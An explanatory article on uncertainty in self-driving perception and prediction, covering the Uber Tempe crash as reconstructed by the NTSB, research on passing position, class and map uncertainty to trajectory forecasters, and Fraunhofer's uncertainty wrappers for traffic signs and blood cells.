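The incidents have little effect on Waymo's crash rate, because hardly any of them caused a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the eleven closed-lane incidents. The incidents could still have been dangerous. If each entry into a closed lane had a one-in-ten chance of a collision, independent of the others, all eleven would still pass without one 31% of the time. The people at risk are road workers and schoolchildren, who did not choose to ride in the car.

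Even a correct comparison with human drivers would not be enough to determine how a car should behave in a particular place. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). According to HeadTopics, the car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, the child had just climbed out of a car in a line of traffic, and the injuries were minor. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, when 17 mph may be too fast even if it would be safe on the same street on a Sunday.

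If the figures hold up, Waymo's average is a strong argument against taking its cars off the road altogether. It does little to support letting them back onto the freeway, because that decision depends on their error rate at closures. Waymo has reported eleven entries into closures but not how many closures its cars encountered, so that rate can't be calculated from the published figures. It would be alarming if the cars had encountered 100 closures, but might be better than human drivers manage if they had encountered 100,000.

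## From uncertain perception to wrong forecasts: the Tempe crash and motion-prediction experiments

Waymo's filings describe what its cars did, but not what the software computed moment to moment. Records of the software's computations are available for an earlier crash. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted her. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software's forecasts of her path were wrong until the car could no longer stop in time.

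### The last six seconds in Tempe

The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The woman was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The times, classes and forecasts below come from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

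| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Forecast path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None, treated as a new object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Used | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Discarded at each switch | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
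| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Used | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Discarded | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded | Along the car's own lane |

The class mattered because the software used it to assign the object a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to travel along that lane. The software forecast a path from this goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

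A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 5.6 m in four seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. Two positions recorded half a second apart would be enough to reveal that movement. But the software kept forecasting the path of either a stationary object or a vehicle keeping to its lane. Neither moves sideways, so both forecasts placed the woman to the car's left, out of its path.

The lost history does not explain every wrong forecast. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her classification had lasted long enough for the software to use her history, but it still forecast a path along the left lane. It had classified her first as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and both classes came with the wrong goal. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have forecast the crossing from her observed movement. According to the NTSB, the design did not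 allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The last forecast was also wrong about her direction. It predicted that she would cycle along the car's lane, and it indicated a collision only because she was already in that lane.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of whether the SUV could have stopped if its forecasts had been correct. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) needs roughly 42 m to stop. The SUV was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash and nearly 50 m away at 2.6 seconds, so a correct forecast at either time would have left room to stop. At 1.5 seconds, less than 30 m remained, which was too little. The SUV was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

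### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, rather than the system's forecasts, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up only 1 second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or to hit her at a lower speed.

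The agency listed Uber's safety culture as a contributing factor. The company had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators too little and done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan, as Fortune (2019) reported. The agency also listed the woman's decision to cross where she did, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment, and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

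Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variants of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

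The NTSB's view makes sense for a test programme. Software under development will misread some situations, so a company testing it on public roads needs a second safeguard that works when the software fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which may have made the operator's task seem unnecessary. In a car without an operator, however, the forecast is much closer to being the last safeguard.

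Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, describes a simulation in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. This version classified the woman correctly 88 m away and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers already knew the crash in detail. The simulation shows that the sensor data were good enough for a correct forecast, but because the new version contained other changes, it does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

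### What is lost between detection and planning

Many driving systems divide their work among four stages. A detector finds objects in the sensor data and estimates each one's position and class. A tracker decides which detections over time belong to the same object. A forecaster predicts where each object will go, and a planner chooses the car's own path. Engineers can build and test each stage separately, but they must decide what each stage passes to the next.

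Perception systems usually pass on only their best guess. A detector may calculate a 55% probability that an object is a bicycle and a 45% probability that it is a pedestrian, then send on only "bicycle". The tracker may find two detections that could each be the bicycle it is tracking, choose the nearer one and send on a single position. The forecaster then receives one class and one series of positions, just as it would if the detector and tracker had been certain. Its own uncertainty covers what a bicycle might do next, but not the possibility that the object isn't a bicycle.

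Errors also accumulate along the chain. If three stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. In Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, a wrong prediction about another vehicle led to a wrong decision to drive on.

According to the NTSB, Uber's software worked from one class at a time. Passing on the probabilities of all classes might have helped, but only if the software had given "pedestrian" a reasonable probability and had a suitable forecast for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

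### The law of total variance

The cost of not knowing an object's class can be calculated. Let X be the object's future position and C its class. The law of total variance is

Var(X) = E[Var(X | C)] + Var(E[X | C]).

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The first term on the right is the average variance within a class. The second is the variance of the class means, which measures how far apart the classes' forecasts are. The law holds because the difference between a position and the overall mean equals the difference between the position and its class mean plus the difference between the class mean and the overall mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the differences within each class cancel out.

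Suppose an object is equally likely to be a cyclist moving at 4 m/s or a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s. After 2 seconds, the cyclist would on average have moved 8 m and the pedestrian 3 m. Within each class, the standard deviation is 0.5 m because individual speeds vary, so the variance within classes is 0.5² = 0.25. The overall mean is 5.5 m, and each class mean is 2.5 m away from it, so the variance between classes is 2.5² = 6.25. The total variance is 6.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.55 m. Uncertainty about the class accounts for 96% of the variance.

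A system that passes on only the label "cyclist" reports a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the object is a pedestrian, the forecast is 5 m off, ten times the reported standard deviation.

The class uncertainty remains important even when the detector is fairly sure. If p is the probability of a cyclist, the variance between the classes is p × (1 − p) × 5²:

| Probability of a cyclist | Variance within classes | Variance between classes | Total standard deviation | Share due to class |
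|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 6.25 | 2.55 m | 96% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.58 m | 90% |
| 99% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 m | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.52 m | 9% |

At 99% certainty about the class, the remaining doubt contributes as much variance as all other sources combined. This contribution grows with time, because the two forecasts move apart by another 2.5 m every second.

Tracking history is the obvious way to reduce this uncertainty. In half a second, the cyclist covers 2 m and the pedestrian 0.75 m, so a tracker that measures positions to within 20 or 30 cm can usually distinguish them by speed, even when the detector can't distinguish them by shape. Uber's software discarded this history each time the object's classification became uncertain, which is when the history was most useful.

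The total variance is still an incomplete description. A single bell curve with a mean of 5.5 m and a standard deviation of 2.55 m puts about 15% of its probability between 5 m and 6 m, but the true probability is about 0.003%, since a cyclist will be well past that stretch and a pedestrian will not have reached it. A forecaster should keep the cyclist and pedestrian possibilities separate where it can.

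### Forecasts from uncertain positions

*Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) attributes two fatal crashes, including the one in Tempe, partly to passing on perception errors as if they were certain. Many trackers already calculate how uncertain each position is, but most forecasters ignored that figure. The researchers gave an existing forecaster, Trajectron++, the tracker's uncertainty as an additional input.

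This was not enough by itself. The usual training method scores a forecast by the probability it gives to the position the object actually reached. A model can raise its score by concentrating its probability more tightly around that position, so training pushes it towards overconfidence whatever its inputs. The researchers therefore added a second term to the training objective, which penalises the difference between the forecast and a distribution centred on the true position whose spread matches the tracker's uncertainty.

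They tested the method on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. In the most realistic test, an actual detector and tracker processed the lidar data, and the baseline was the original Trajectron++. The results for vehicles after 3 seconds were:

| Measure | Trajectron++ | With tracker uncertainty | Perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final position | 3.66 m | 3.09 m | n/a |
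| True positions within 1 standard deviation | 4% | 36% | 39% |
| Within 2 standard deviations | 15% | 55% | 86% |
| Within 3 standard deviations | 21% | 67% | 99% |

The error fell by 16%. The stated uncertainty became much more realistic but was still too small, since a third of the vehicles ended up outside a region that should have contained 99% of them.

The method improves accuracy more when its inputs are poor. When the tracker received perfect detections instead, the error fell by only 9%, from 2.34 m to 2.12 m. On ETH and UCY, two older collections of pedestrian recordings, the error after 4.8 seconds rose slightly, from 1.13 m to 1.16 m, although calibration improved a great deal. The main benefit of the method is therefore a better estimate of the error, though it also reduces the error where perception is noisy.

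A more recent method also passes on uncertainty about which detection belongs to which person. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) applies the law of total variance to the candidate detections. The variance within candidates reflects how precisely the detector located each one, and the variance between them reflects uncertainty about the match. If two equally likely candidates are 2 m apart, uncertainty about the match alone contributes a standard deviation of 1 m. The method then merges the candidates into a single bell curve, so it has the same weakness as the curve centred on 5.5 m.

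The experiments tested three forecasters on surveillance videos of pedestrians, using the output of a real tracker. On footage from Oxford, adding the tracking uncertainty to the inputs improved all three. Training also mattered. In the main experiment, every version received the uncertainty and only the training differed. When one forecaster, VISTA, had trained on clean, hand-checked tracks, its 95% regions contained the true position only 26% of the time on the Oxford footage. After training with simulated tracking errors and a teacher model that had seen the clean tracks, the figure rose to 86%, and the average error of its best forecast out of 20 fell from 1.57 m to 0.56 m.

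This is a distribution shift between two parts of the same system. A forecaster trained only on clean tracks has not learned what a large uncertainty implies, and it does not learn this from receiving the uncertainty values at run time. VISTA's improvement came with larger 95% regions, which grew from 0.84 m² to 8.03 m². Another forecaster, MART, improved its coverage from 83% to 98% with slightly smaller regions, so better coverage does not always require larger regions.

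Da Silva Martins and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, cleaning up the tracks before forecasting. A Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements, reduced MART's error on the Oxford footage from 0.81 m to 0.76 m. But the filter removed evidence that the tracks were unreliable along with some of the noise. MART's 95% regions shrank by more than half and contained the true position only 75% of the time, down from 83%.

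Neither of these methods would have fully solved the problem in Tempe. The 2026 method does not handle missing observations or a tracker that has already confused two people. The Tempe car's software discarded the pedestrian's history, which is more like those failures than like an imprecise position.

### Forecasts from uncertain classes

A second 2021 paper, *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues), deals with uncertainty about what an object is. It also builds on Trajectron++, which treats an object differently according to its most likely class. Its version, HAICU, receives the probabilities of all classes along with the object's position and speed. HAICU also uses one simple model of movement for every object, because a model that only allows car-like turns would be wrong for a pedestrian whom the detector has misclassified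 as a car.

Perception systems regularly change how they classify an object, though Tempe was an extreme case. In the Lyft Level 5 dataset, which contains 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto, the most likely class changed during observation for 2.1% of objects. Most of these changes were to or from "unknown", but 14,500 objects switched between two known classes, including a nearby car that the system classified as a pedestrian in the middle of an intersection. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of the switches, so most lasted longer than a brief flicker.

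The Lyft data was a poor test of HAICU because Lyft's perception system gave nearly all the probability to one class, even for objects whose class later changed. The full probabilities therefore added little information, and HAICU performed much like a version that received only the top class. The researchers released a second dataset, PUP, with 1,637 scenes from Tokyo and much less certain class probabilities. They report that HAICU forecast significantly better than existing methods when the class was uncertain, without losing accuracy overall.

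PUP's probabilities may have the opposite fault. The class probabilities for cars in PUP had an average entropy of 1.10, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are and is 0 when one class has all the probability. The same perception system chose the right class 96.8% of the time on a separate set of images from the region. With 11 classes, a calibrated classifier with that accuracy could have an average entropy of at most about 0.3. Unless the PUP scenes were much harder than the separate images, PUP's class probabilities were far too spread out. A forecaster can learn to correct for this if the fault is consistent, but the correction will not work for a perception system like Lyft's.

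### Forecasts from maps that the car draws itself

Motion prediction also requires lane locations. Many driving systems get these from detailed maps prepared in advance, which are expensive to maintain and restrict the car to the mapped area. Newer methods build the map from the car's sensors as it drives. These maps contain errors, and at first the methods did not indicate which parts were uncertain.

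Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, modified several mapping methods to estimate the uncertainty of each point on a lane line or road edge. Mapping accuracy stayed about the same. They then gave the points, the uncertainties and the probabilities of each line type to two forecasters, HiVT and DenseTNT, which predicted 3 seconds of movement in scenes from the nuScenes dataset. Forecasts were up to 15% better than with the same pairings of mapping method and forecaster without uncertainty, and training took up to 50% less time. These are the best results among several pairings, so the typical gain was smaller.

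The estimated uncertainty was high in places where a person would also hesitate, such as behind a parked car, far from the cameras or in a crowded parking lot. Here too, keeping earlier observations made perception less uncertain. StreamMapNet, a mapping method that remembers earlier images, was more certain than the others about a stretch of road hidden by a parked car because it had seen that stretch a moment before.

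*Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025), however, reports that earlier ways of using map uncertainty generally made DenseTNT's forecasts worse than they were without it. The paper proposes describing the uncertainty differently and adding a gate that uses motion information. These changes improved both forecasters, and the new method did better than the earlier ones in nearly every combination. If the finding is right, extra information can make forecasts worse when the forecaster has no good way to decide when to use it.

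*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) separates uncertainty about where a line is from uncertainty about what kind of line it is. In its examples, HiVT and DenseTNT predicted paths that crossed the edge of the road without this uncertainty information and more plausible paths with it. These selected examples show that the method can help, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

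The case for passing uncertainty on to forecasters is stronger in 2026 than in 2021, but more conditional. Passing on uncertainty about positions, classes and maps has improved the predictions of several forecasters. The size of the gain varies with the forecaster and the quality of its inputs, and some combinations showed no gain until researchers changed how the forecaster used the information. Nearly all the figures come from people testing their own methods. The tests also compare forecasts with recorded movements, so they don't show whether a car that plans with these forecasts would drive more safely.

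### Calibration and the fear of a timid car

Passing on a bad estimate of uncertainty may be no better than passing on none. The estimate has to be calibrated, and the experiments give good reason to doubt that it usually is. Lyft's class probabilities were too confident, and those in PUP were probably too cautious. Da Silva Martins and colleagues calculate a detection's uncertainty from the size of the box around the person and the detector's confidence, and warn that this is only a rough indication. On the Oxford footage, the forecasts were more reliable when the researchers judged the tracker's possible matches by how much the boxes overlapped than by the tracker's own internal scores.

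One response is to correct the final forecast. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, forecast ranges for a vehicle's acceleration and rate of turning, then use the laws of motion to calculate the resulting range of positions. They also compare several versions of the model, using the law of total variance to add the average variance within each version to the disagreement between them. Then they use conformal prediction, which measures forecast errors on held-out data and resizes the predicted regions until they contain, say, 95% of the true positions. On highway recordings, the regions could reach the desired coverage.

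That coverage is an average across situations, so it can be far too low in dense traffic, and it may not hold on a wet road or in a new city.

The other part of the objection is that a car that accounts for every doubt may hardly move. Some of that excess caution comes from describing the uncertainty badly. Suppose a planner avoids enough road to cover the position of the cyclist or pedestrian from the earlier example with 95% probability. With the single bell curve, it must avoid everything from 0.5 m to 10.5 m ahead of the object's starting point. Keeping the two possibilities separate reduces the road it must avoid from 10 m to about 4 m, with 2 m for each possibility.

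Best guesses can also make a self-driving car too cautious. Ivanovic and colleagues show an example in which another car is mislabeled as a pedestrian in the input to Trajectron++. The forecast suddenly spreads over a large area, since a pedestrian could turn in any direction, and the planner swerves in response. If the input had indicated that the object was probably a car, Trajectron++ could have given most of that area a low probability.

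When Uber's software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay because it was concerned about false alarms and the unnecessary manoeuvres they could cause. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 19 m during it. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

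The concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. But the delay applied to real emergencies as well as false ones, and the software had no better way to tell them apart than to wait. A calibrated probability of collision would let a planner brake gently when the risk is small and harder as it grows. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, according to the NTSB. The company was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence of what would happen at 45 mph.

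### Training the whole chain together

Some researchers would avoid the problem by dividing the work less strictly. An end-to-end system learns detection, tracking and forecasting together, directly from sensor data, and some versions include planning. The stages can then exchange long lists of numbers instead of a label and a position, and training determines what the numbers contain. If doubt about an object's class is useful for the forecast, the system can learn to preserve it without an engineer choosing a formula for it. Gu and colleagues call such systems promising and the most closely integrated available.

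Joint training is a strong answer to the complaint that hand-made uncertainty estimates are badly calibrated, because it adjusts every stage to the errors of the one before. It also avoids the mismatch that VISTA had after training on clean tracks. But if the training objective rewards overconfident forecasts, as Ivanovic and colleagues found the usual one does, joint training will make the whole system overconfident. And if the training data contain few people crossing away from crosswalks, the system has little opportunity to learn to preserve its uncertainty about such a person.

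The uncertainty in an end-to-end system is also implicit, which makes it harder to examine. With HAICU, an engineer can change an object's probabilities from "mostly car" to "mostly pedestrian" and see how the forecast responds, but an end-to-end system may have no such probabilities to change. Gu and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two approaches by adding explicit map uncertainty to end-to-end systems.

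In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB could explain the forecasts because Uber's software had recorded a class and a predicted path for the woman at each moment, and that explanation pointed to a specific repair. If the software had represented the same uncertainty in thousands of unlabelled numbers, the investigators would have known that the car failed to brake, but finding out why would have been much harder.

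## Traffic sign recognition with an error estimate for each situation

Engineers can also keep the uncertainty estimate outside the model, where they can read and check it. Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering research institute, developed one such method, the uncertainty wrapper. It leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a much simpler program that estimates from the situation how likely the model's current answer is to be wrong. Kläs and Sembach introduced the method in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019), and the institute has since tested it on traffic signs, pedestrians and blood cells.

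The main reason for the separation is that a good answer and a good error estimate need different inputs (Kläs, 2018, *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI*). Knowing that an image has low resolution doesn't help a model recognise a stop sign, so training often eliminates that information. But low resolution is good evidence that the answer may be wrong. A wrapper can also use information that the model never receives, such as a GPS position.

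### Model fit, input quality and scope compliance

Kläs divides the uncertainty about a model's answer according to its source:

- Model fit covers the errors that remain even when the inputs are good and the model is working in its intended conditions.
- Input quality covers the additional errors caused by poor inputs, such as dark or blurred images.
- Scope compliance covers the possibility that the model is working outside its intended conditions.

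Suppose a model misreads 1% of German traffic signs in good images and 15% after dark. Input quality then accounts for 14 percentage points of the error rate at night. If the car crosses into France, neither figure applies, because the test data contained only German signs.

Use of a model can also fall outside its intended scope as time passes. Kläs gives the example of a model intended for all valid traffic signs in Germany, as seen from passenger cars in 2016. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017, so a car using the model there after the changes could be outside its scope.

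Whether a condition belongs to input quality or scope compliance depends on the test data. If engineers have tested the model in snow, they can count its errors there and treat snow as a matter of input quality. Otherwise, snow is out of scope, and they can only guess how well the model will do.

### From test cases to an upper bound

Engineers build a wrapper in seven steps:

1. They choose quality factors, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and decide how to sense each one. For rain, they could use a rain sensor or a second neural network that detects rain in the image.
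2. They run the model on labelled images and record the quality factors and whether each answer was right.
3. An algorithm builds a decision tree from these records. It finds the question that best separates right answers from wrong ones, such as "Is it dark?", splits the images accordingly and repeats the process within each group. The final groups are the leaves of the tree.
4. The engineers count the errors in each leaf again on new images, which must represent the intended conditions in realistic proportions. The algorithm chose its questions to suit the first images, so the error rates there would be too optimistic.
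5. They replace the observed error rate in each leaf with an upper confidence bound.
6. They estimate the probability that the model is out of scope from factors such as GPS position.
7. They combine this probability with the bound from the leaf.

In use, the wrapper measures the factors, follows the tree to a leaf and looks up that leaf's bound. The leaves are the situations in the error-rate formula, but an algorithm sets the boundaries between them.

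The confidence bound is necessary because a small sample can look better than it should. Suppose a leaf contains 1,000 test cases and no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the model would still get all 1,000 right 37% of the time. If it were 0.46%, this would happen only 1% of the time. The upper bound at 99% confidence is therefore 0.46%, which is the solution for q of

(1 − q)^1000 = 0.01.

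The bound depends heavily on the number of cases:

| Error-free cases in the leaf | Bound at 99% confidence | Bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8% | 12.9% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.046% | 0.069% |

A tree with more questions describes the situation more precisely but leaves fewer cases in each leaf. At 99% confidence, the wrapper's upper bound on the error probability can't be below 8.8% for a leaf with 50 cases, even if the model is perfect. The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. A tree with eight levels of yes-or-no questions can have 256 leaves, so two or three of their bounds could be too low by chance.

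Now suppose that the probability of being out of scope is 2%, perhaps because the car is near a border and its GPS signal is poor. The engineers have no representative test data from outside the scope, so they assume that the model always fails there. If q is the bound from the leaf and s the probability of being out of scope, the combined bound is

q × (1 − s) + s = 0.46% × 0.98 + 2% = 2.45%.

The probability of being out of scope accounts for more than four fifths of this total. Halving that probability would lower the total to 1.45%, whereas ten times as many error-free test cases would lower it only to 2.05%. The engineers should therefore improve the position check before they collect more test images.

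Assuming that the model always fails outside its scope is pessimistic, since many French signs resemble German ones. If it failed on only 20% of those inputs, the total would be about 0.85%, but the engineers have no data to justify the 20%. The 99% confidence applies only to the bound from the leaf, not to the 2% probability that an input is outside the scope. That probability is usually partly an expert's judgment, and if it is too low, so is the total.

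### Ten images of the same sign

A car can read a sign several times as it approaches. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested how a wrapper could use these repeated readings. They took 1,307 series of about 30 images each from a German traffic sign benchmark. The benchmark does not record the weather, so they digitally added nine kinds of defect to the images, including rain, darkness, haze, motion blur, dirt and a steamed-up lens. They used historical weather records and street locations to make the combinations of defects realistic.

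The test images came in series of ten, and the model misread 7.89% of them. Taking a majority vote over all the images so far in a series reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. Some of the improvement over the series came from the sign appearing larger as the car approached.

Estimating the error probability of the vote is harder. Multiplying the error probabilities of the individual images assumes that the errors are independent. If a steamed-up lens gives each of ten images a 20% chance of error, multiplying gives a probability of one in ten million. But the lens stays steamed up from one image to the next, so the model may misread all ten in the same way.

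Groß and colleagues compared several methods using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Lower scores are better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from stating too low a probability of an error.

| Estimate for the majority vote | Brier score | Overconfidence |
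|---|---|---|
| Leaf of the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| New tree with information about the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

A program that always states the average error rate of 5.57% would score 0.0526. Using the highest estimate is worse, because it exaggerates the risk so often. The new tree's score is 32% lower than the constant program's. The original wrapper, applied to single images without a vote, scored only 9% below the equivalent constant estimate, so rain, darkness and the other defects alone explained rather little about which images the model would misread.

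The new tree did better because it also used four facts about the series: the share of answers that agreed with the vote, the number of images, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the answers that agreed. A tree using only the share and the total certainty did as well as one using all four. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever its classification changed. This wrapper treats such changes as evidence of uncertainty, and clears the history only when the tracker finds a new sign. The researchers used ready-made series, so they did not test what happens when a tracker confuses two signs.

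For 65.9% of the cases, the wrapper could put an upper bound of 0.72% on the error probability with 99.9% confidence. This guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the roughly 110,000 images used to calculate the bounds came from 28 altered versions of only 392 series. In the worst case, the model would get all the images of a sign right or all of them wrong, and the evidence would amount to 392 cases. Even with no errors, these would support a bound no lower than 1.7%. The altered versions differ, so the right bound is probably between the two. The new tree showed no overconfidence on a further 392 series, which is reassuring, but those images came from the same benchmark and the same software had added the rain.

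### Sudden jumps between leaves

A decision tree has sharp boundaries. If it splits on whether a pedestrian is more than 15 m away, the estimated error probability may jump from 3% to 9% when the measured distance changes from 14.9 m to 15.1 m. A noisy distance sensor could then make a car slow down and speed up repeatedly. Both estimates may be correct as averages for their leaves, but neither describes cases near the boundary well.

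Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, compared the ordinary decision tree with five smoother alternatives. They simulated drives through a town in varying weather and used YOLOv3, a standard object detector, to find pedestrians up to 25 m away. Each wrapper estimated the probability that YOLOv3 had failed to detect a pedestrian correctly. The training, calibration and test sets together contained about two million cases.

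A random forest, which averages the estimates of many trees, had a slightly better Brier score than the ordinary tree, 0.119 against 0.122. The other methods let a case follow several weighted branches at once, so that 14.9 m and 15.1 m lead to nearly the same estimate. They gave the smoothest estimates but scored worse, between 0.136 and 0.163. Gerber and colleagues found that all five alternatives were much more overconfident than the tree, and concluded that the choice of method depends on the application.

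The overconfidence figures may depend heavily on how they were calculated. Separating overconfidence from the rest of the Brier score requires grouping cases with the same estimate and comparing that estimate with the group's error rate. An ordinary tree gives only a few different estimates, so the groups are large. A smooth method can give almost every case its own estimate, and a group of one has an error rate of either 0% or 100%. An estimated error probability of 10% then counts as overconfident whenever the detector was wrong, even if 10% was exactly right on average. The results fit this explanation, because the same calculation implies that the methods with the worst overall scores separated correct detections from incorrect ones almost perfectly, which is hard to believe.

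The ordinary tree still has an important advantage, because engineers can trace its estimate to a count of errors in one leaf. An estimate from a weighted mixture of leaves does not come from a single count, so the confidence bound no longer strictly applies.

### Blood cells from 100 donors

In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tried the method on flow cytometry, which identifies cells in a blood sample by their reactions to lasers and fluorescent markers. Their samples from 100 healthy donors gave about 6.9 million measured events, each normally a single cell. Four small neural networks identified lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells, and three of their subtypes. Specialists had already labelled the cells by drawing boundaries on plots of the measurements.

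The quality factors in this study included each cell's context within the whole sample. For example, a cell in a sparse region of the plot, or one whose neighbours the network had classified differently, might be harder to identify. For natural killer cells, such factors improved the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043. For B and T cells, where the networks made very few errors, the simple marker readings were enough.

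The wrapper turns the uncertainty about single cells into a range for the whole sample. Suppose a network identifies 300 of 1,000 cells as lymphocytes with 1% uncertainty each, and the other 700 as something else with 2% uncertainty each. The range is then 297 (300 × 0.99) to 314 (300 + 700 × 0.02) lymphocytes.

These ranges usually contained the specialists' result and tended to be wider when the network was wrong. In one sample, a wide range drew attention to a cluster that the specialists had mislabelled and the network had identified correctly. In another, two cell populations overlapped so much that the markers could not separate them. Checking by hand would not have helped, and the laboratory would have needed a new blood sample or different markers.

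In sample 18, however, the network made a real mistake, and the range was too narrow to include the specialists' result. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that the wrapper failed because cells from one sample are not independent. The calibration data contained 2.3 million events but came from only 33 donors. A problem that occurs in none of 33 donors could still affect up to 13% of donors at 99% confidence, however many cells each donor provides.

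### Estimating whether the model is in scope

Both 2023 studies left out the estimate of scope compliance because all their data came from inside the intended scope. They did not, therefore, test the part of the calculation that contributed most to the 2.45% in the example.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how much this part can matter. In their hypothetical example, a car may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning, and the engineers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this target. With 100,000 test images and no other considerations, they need to see fewer than 149 misses. Each further consideration changes the miss rate that they can accept from testing:

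| Consideration, added to those above it | Highest acceptable bound from testing |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% probability of being out of scope | 0.15% |
| Warnings that catch at least 30% of the misses | 0.21% |
| GPS check that catches 49.5% of out-of-scope cases | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.15% |

The engineers estimate the figure for warnings as cautiously as the figures for the leaves of the tree. In the example, the warnings catch 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but with so few misses the engineers can claim only 30%. Wrong labels have a large effect because the calculation counts each one as a hidden miss. Checking the labels could therefore help as much as improving the model.

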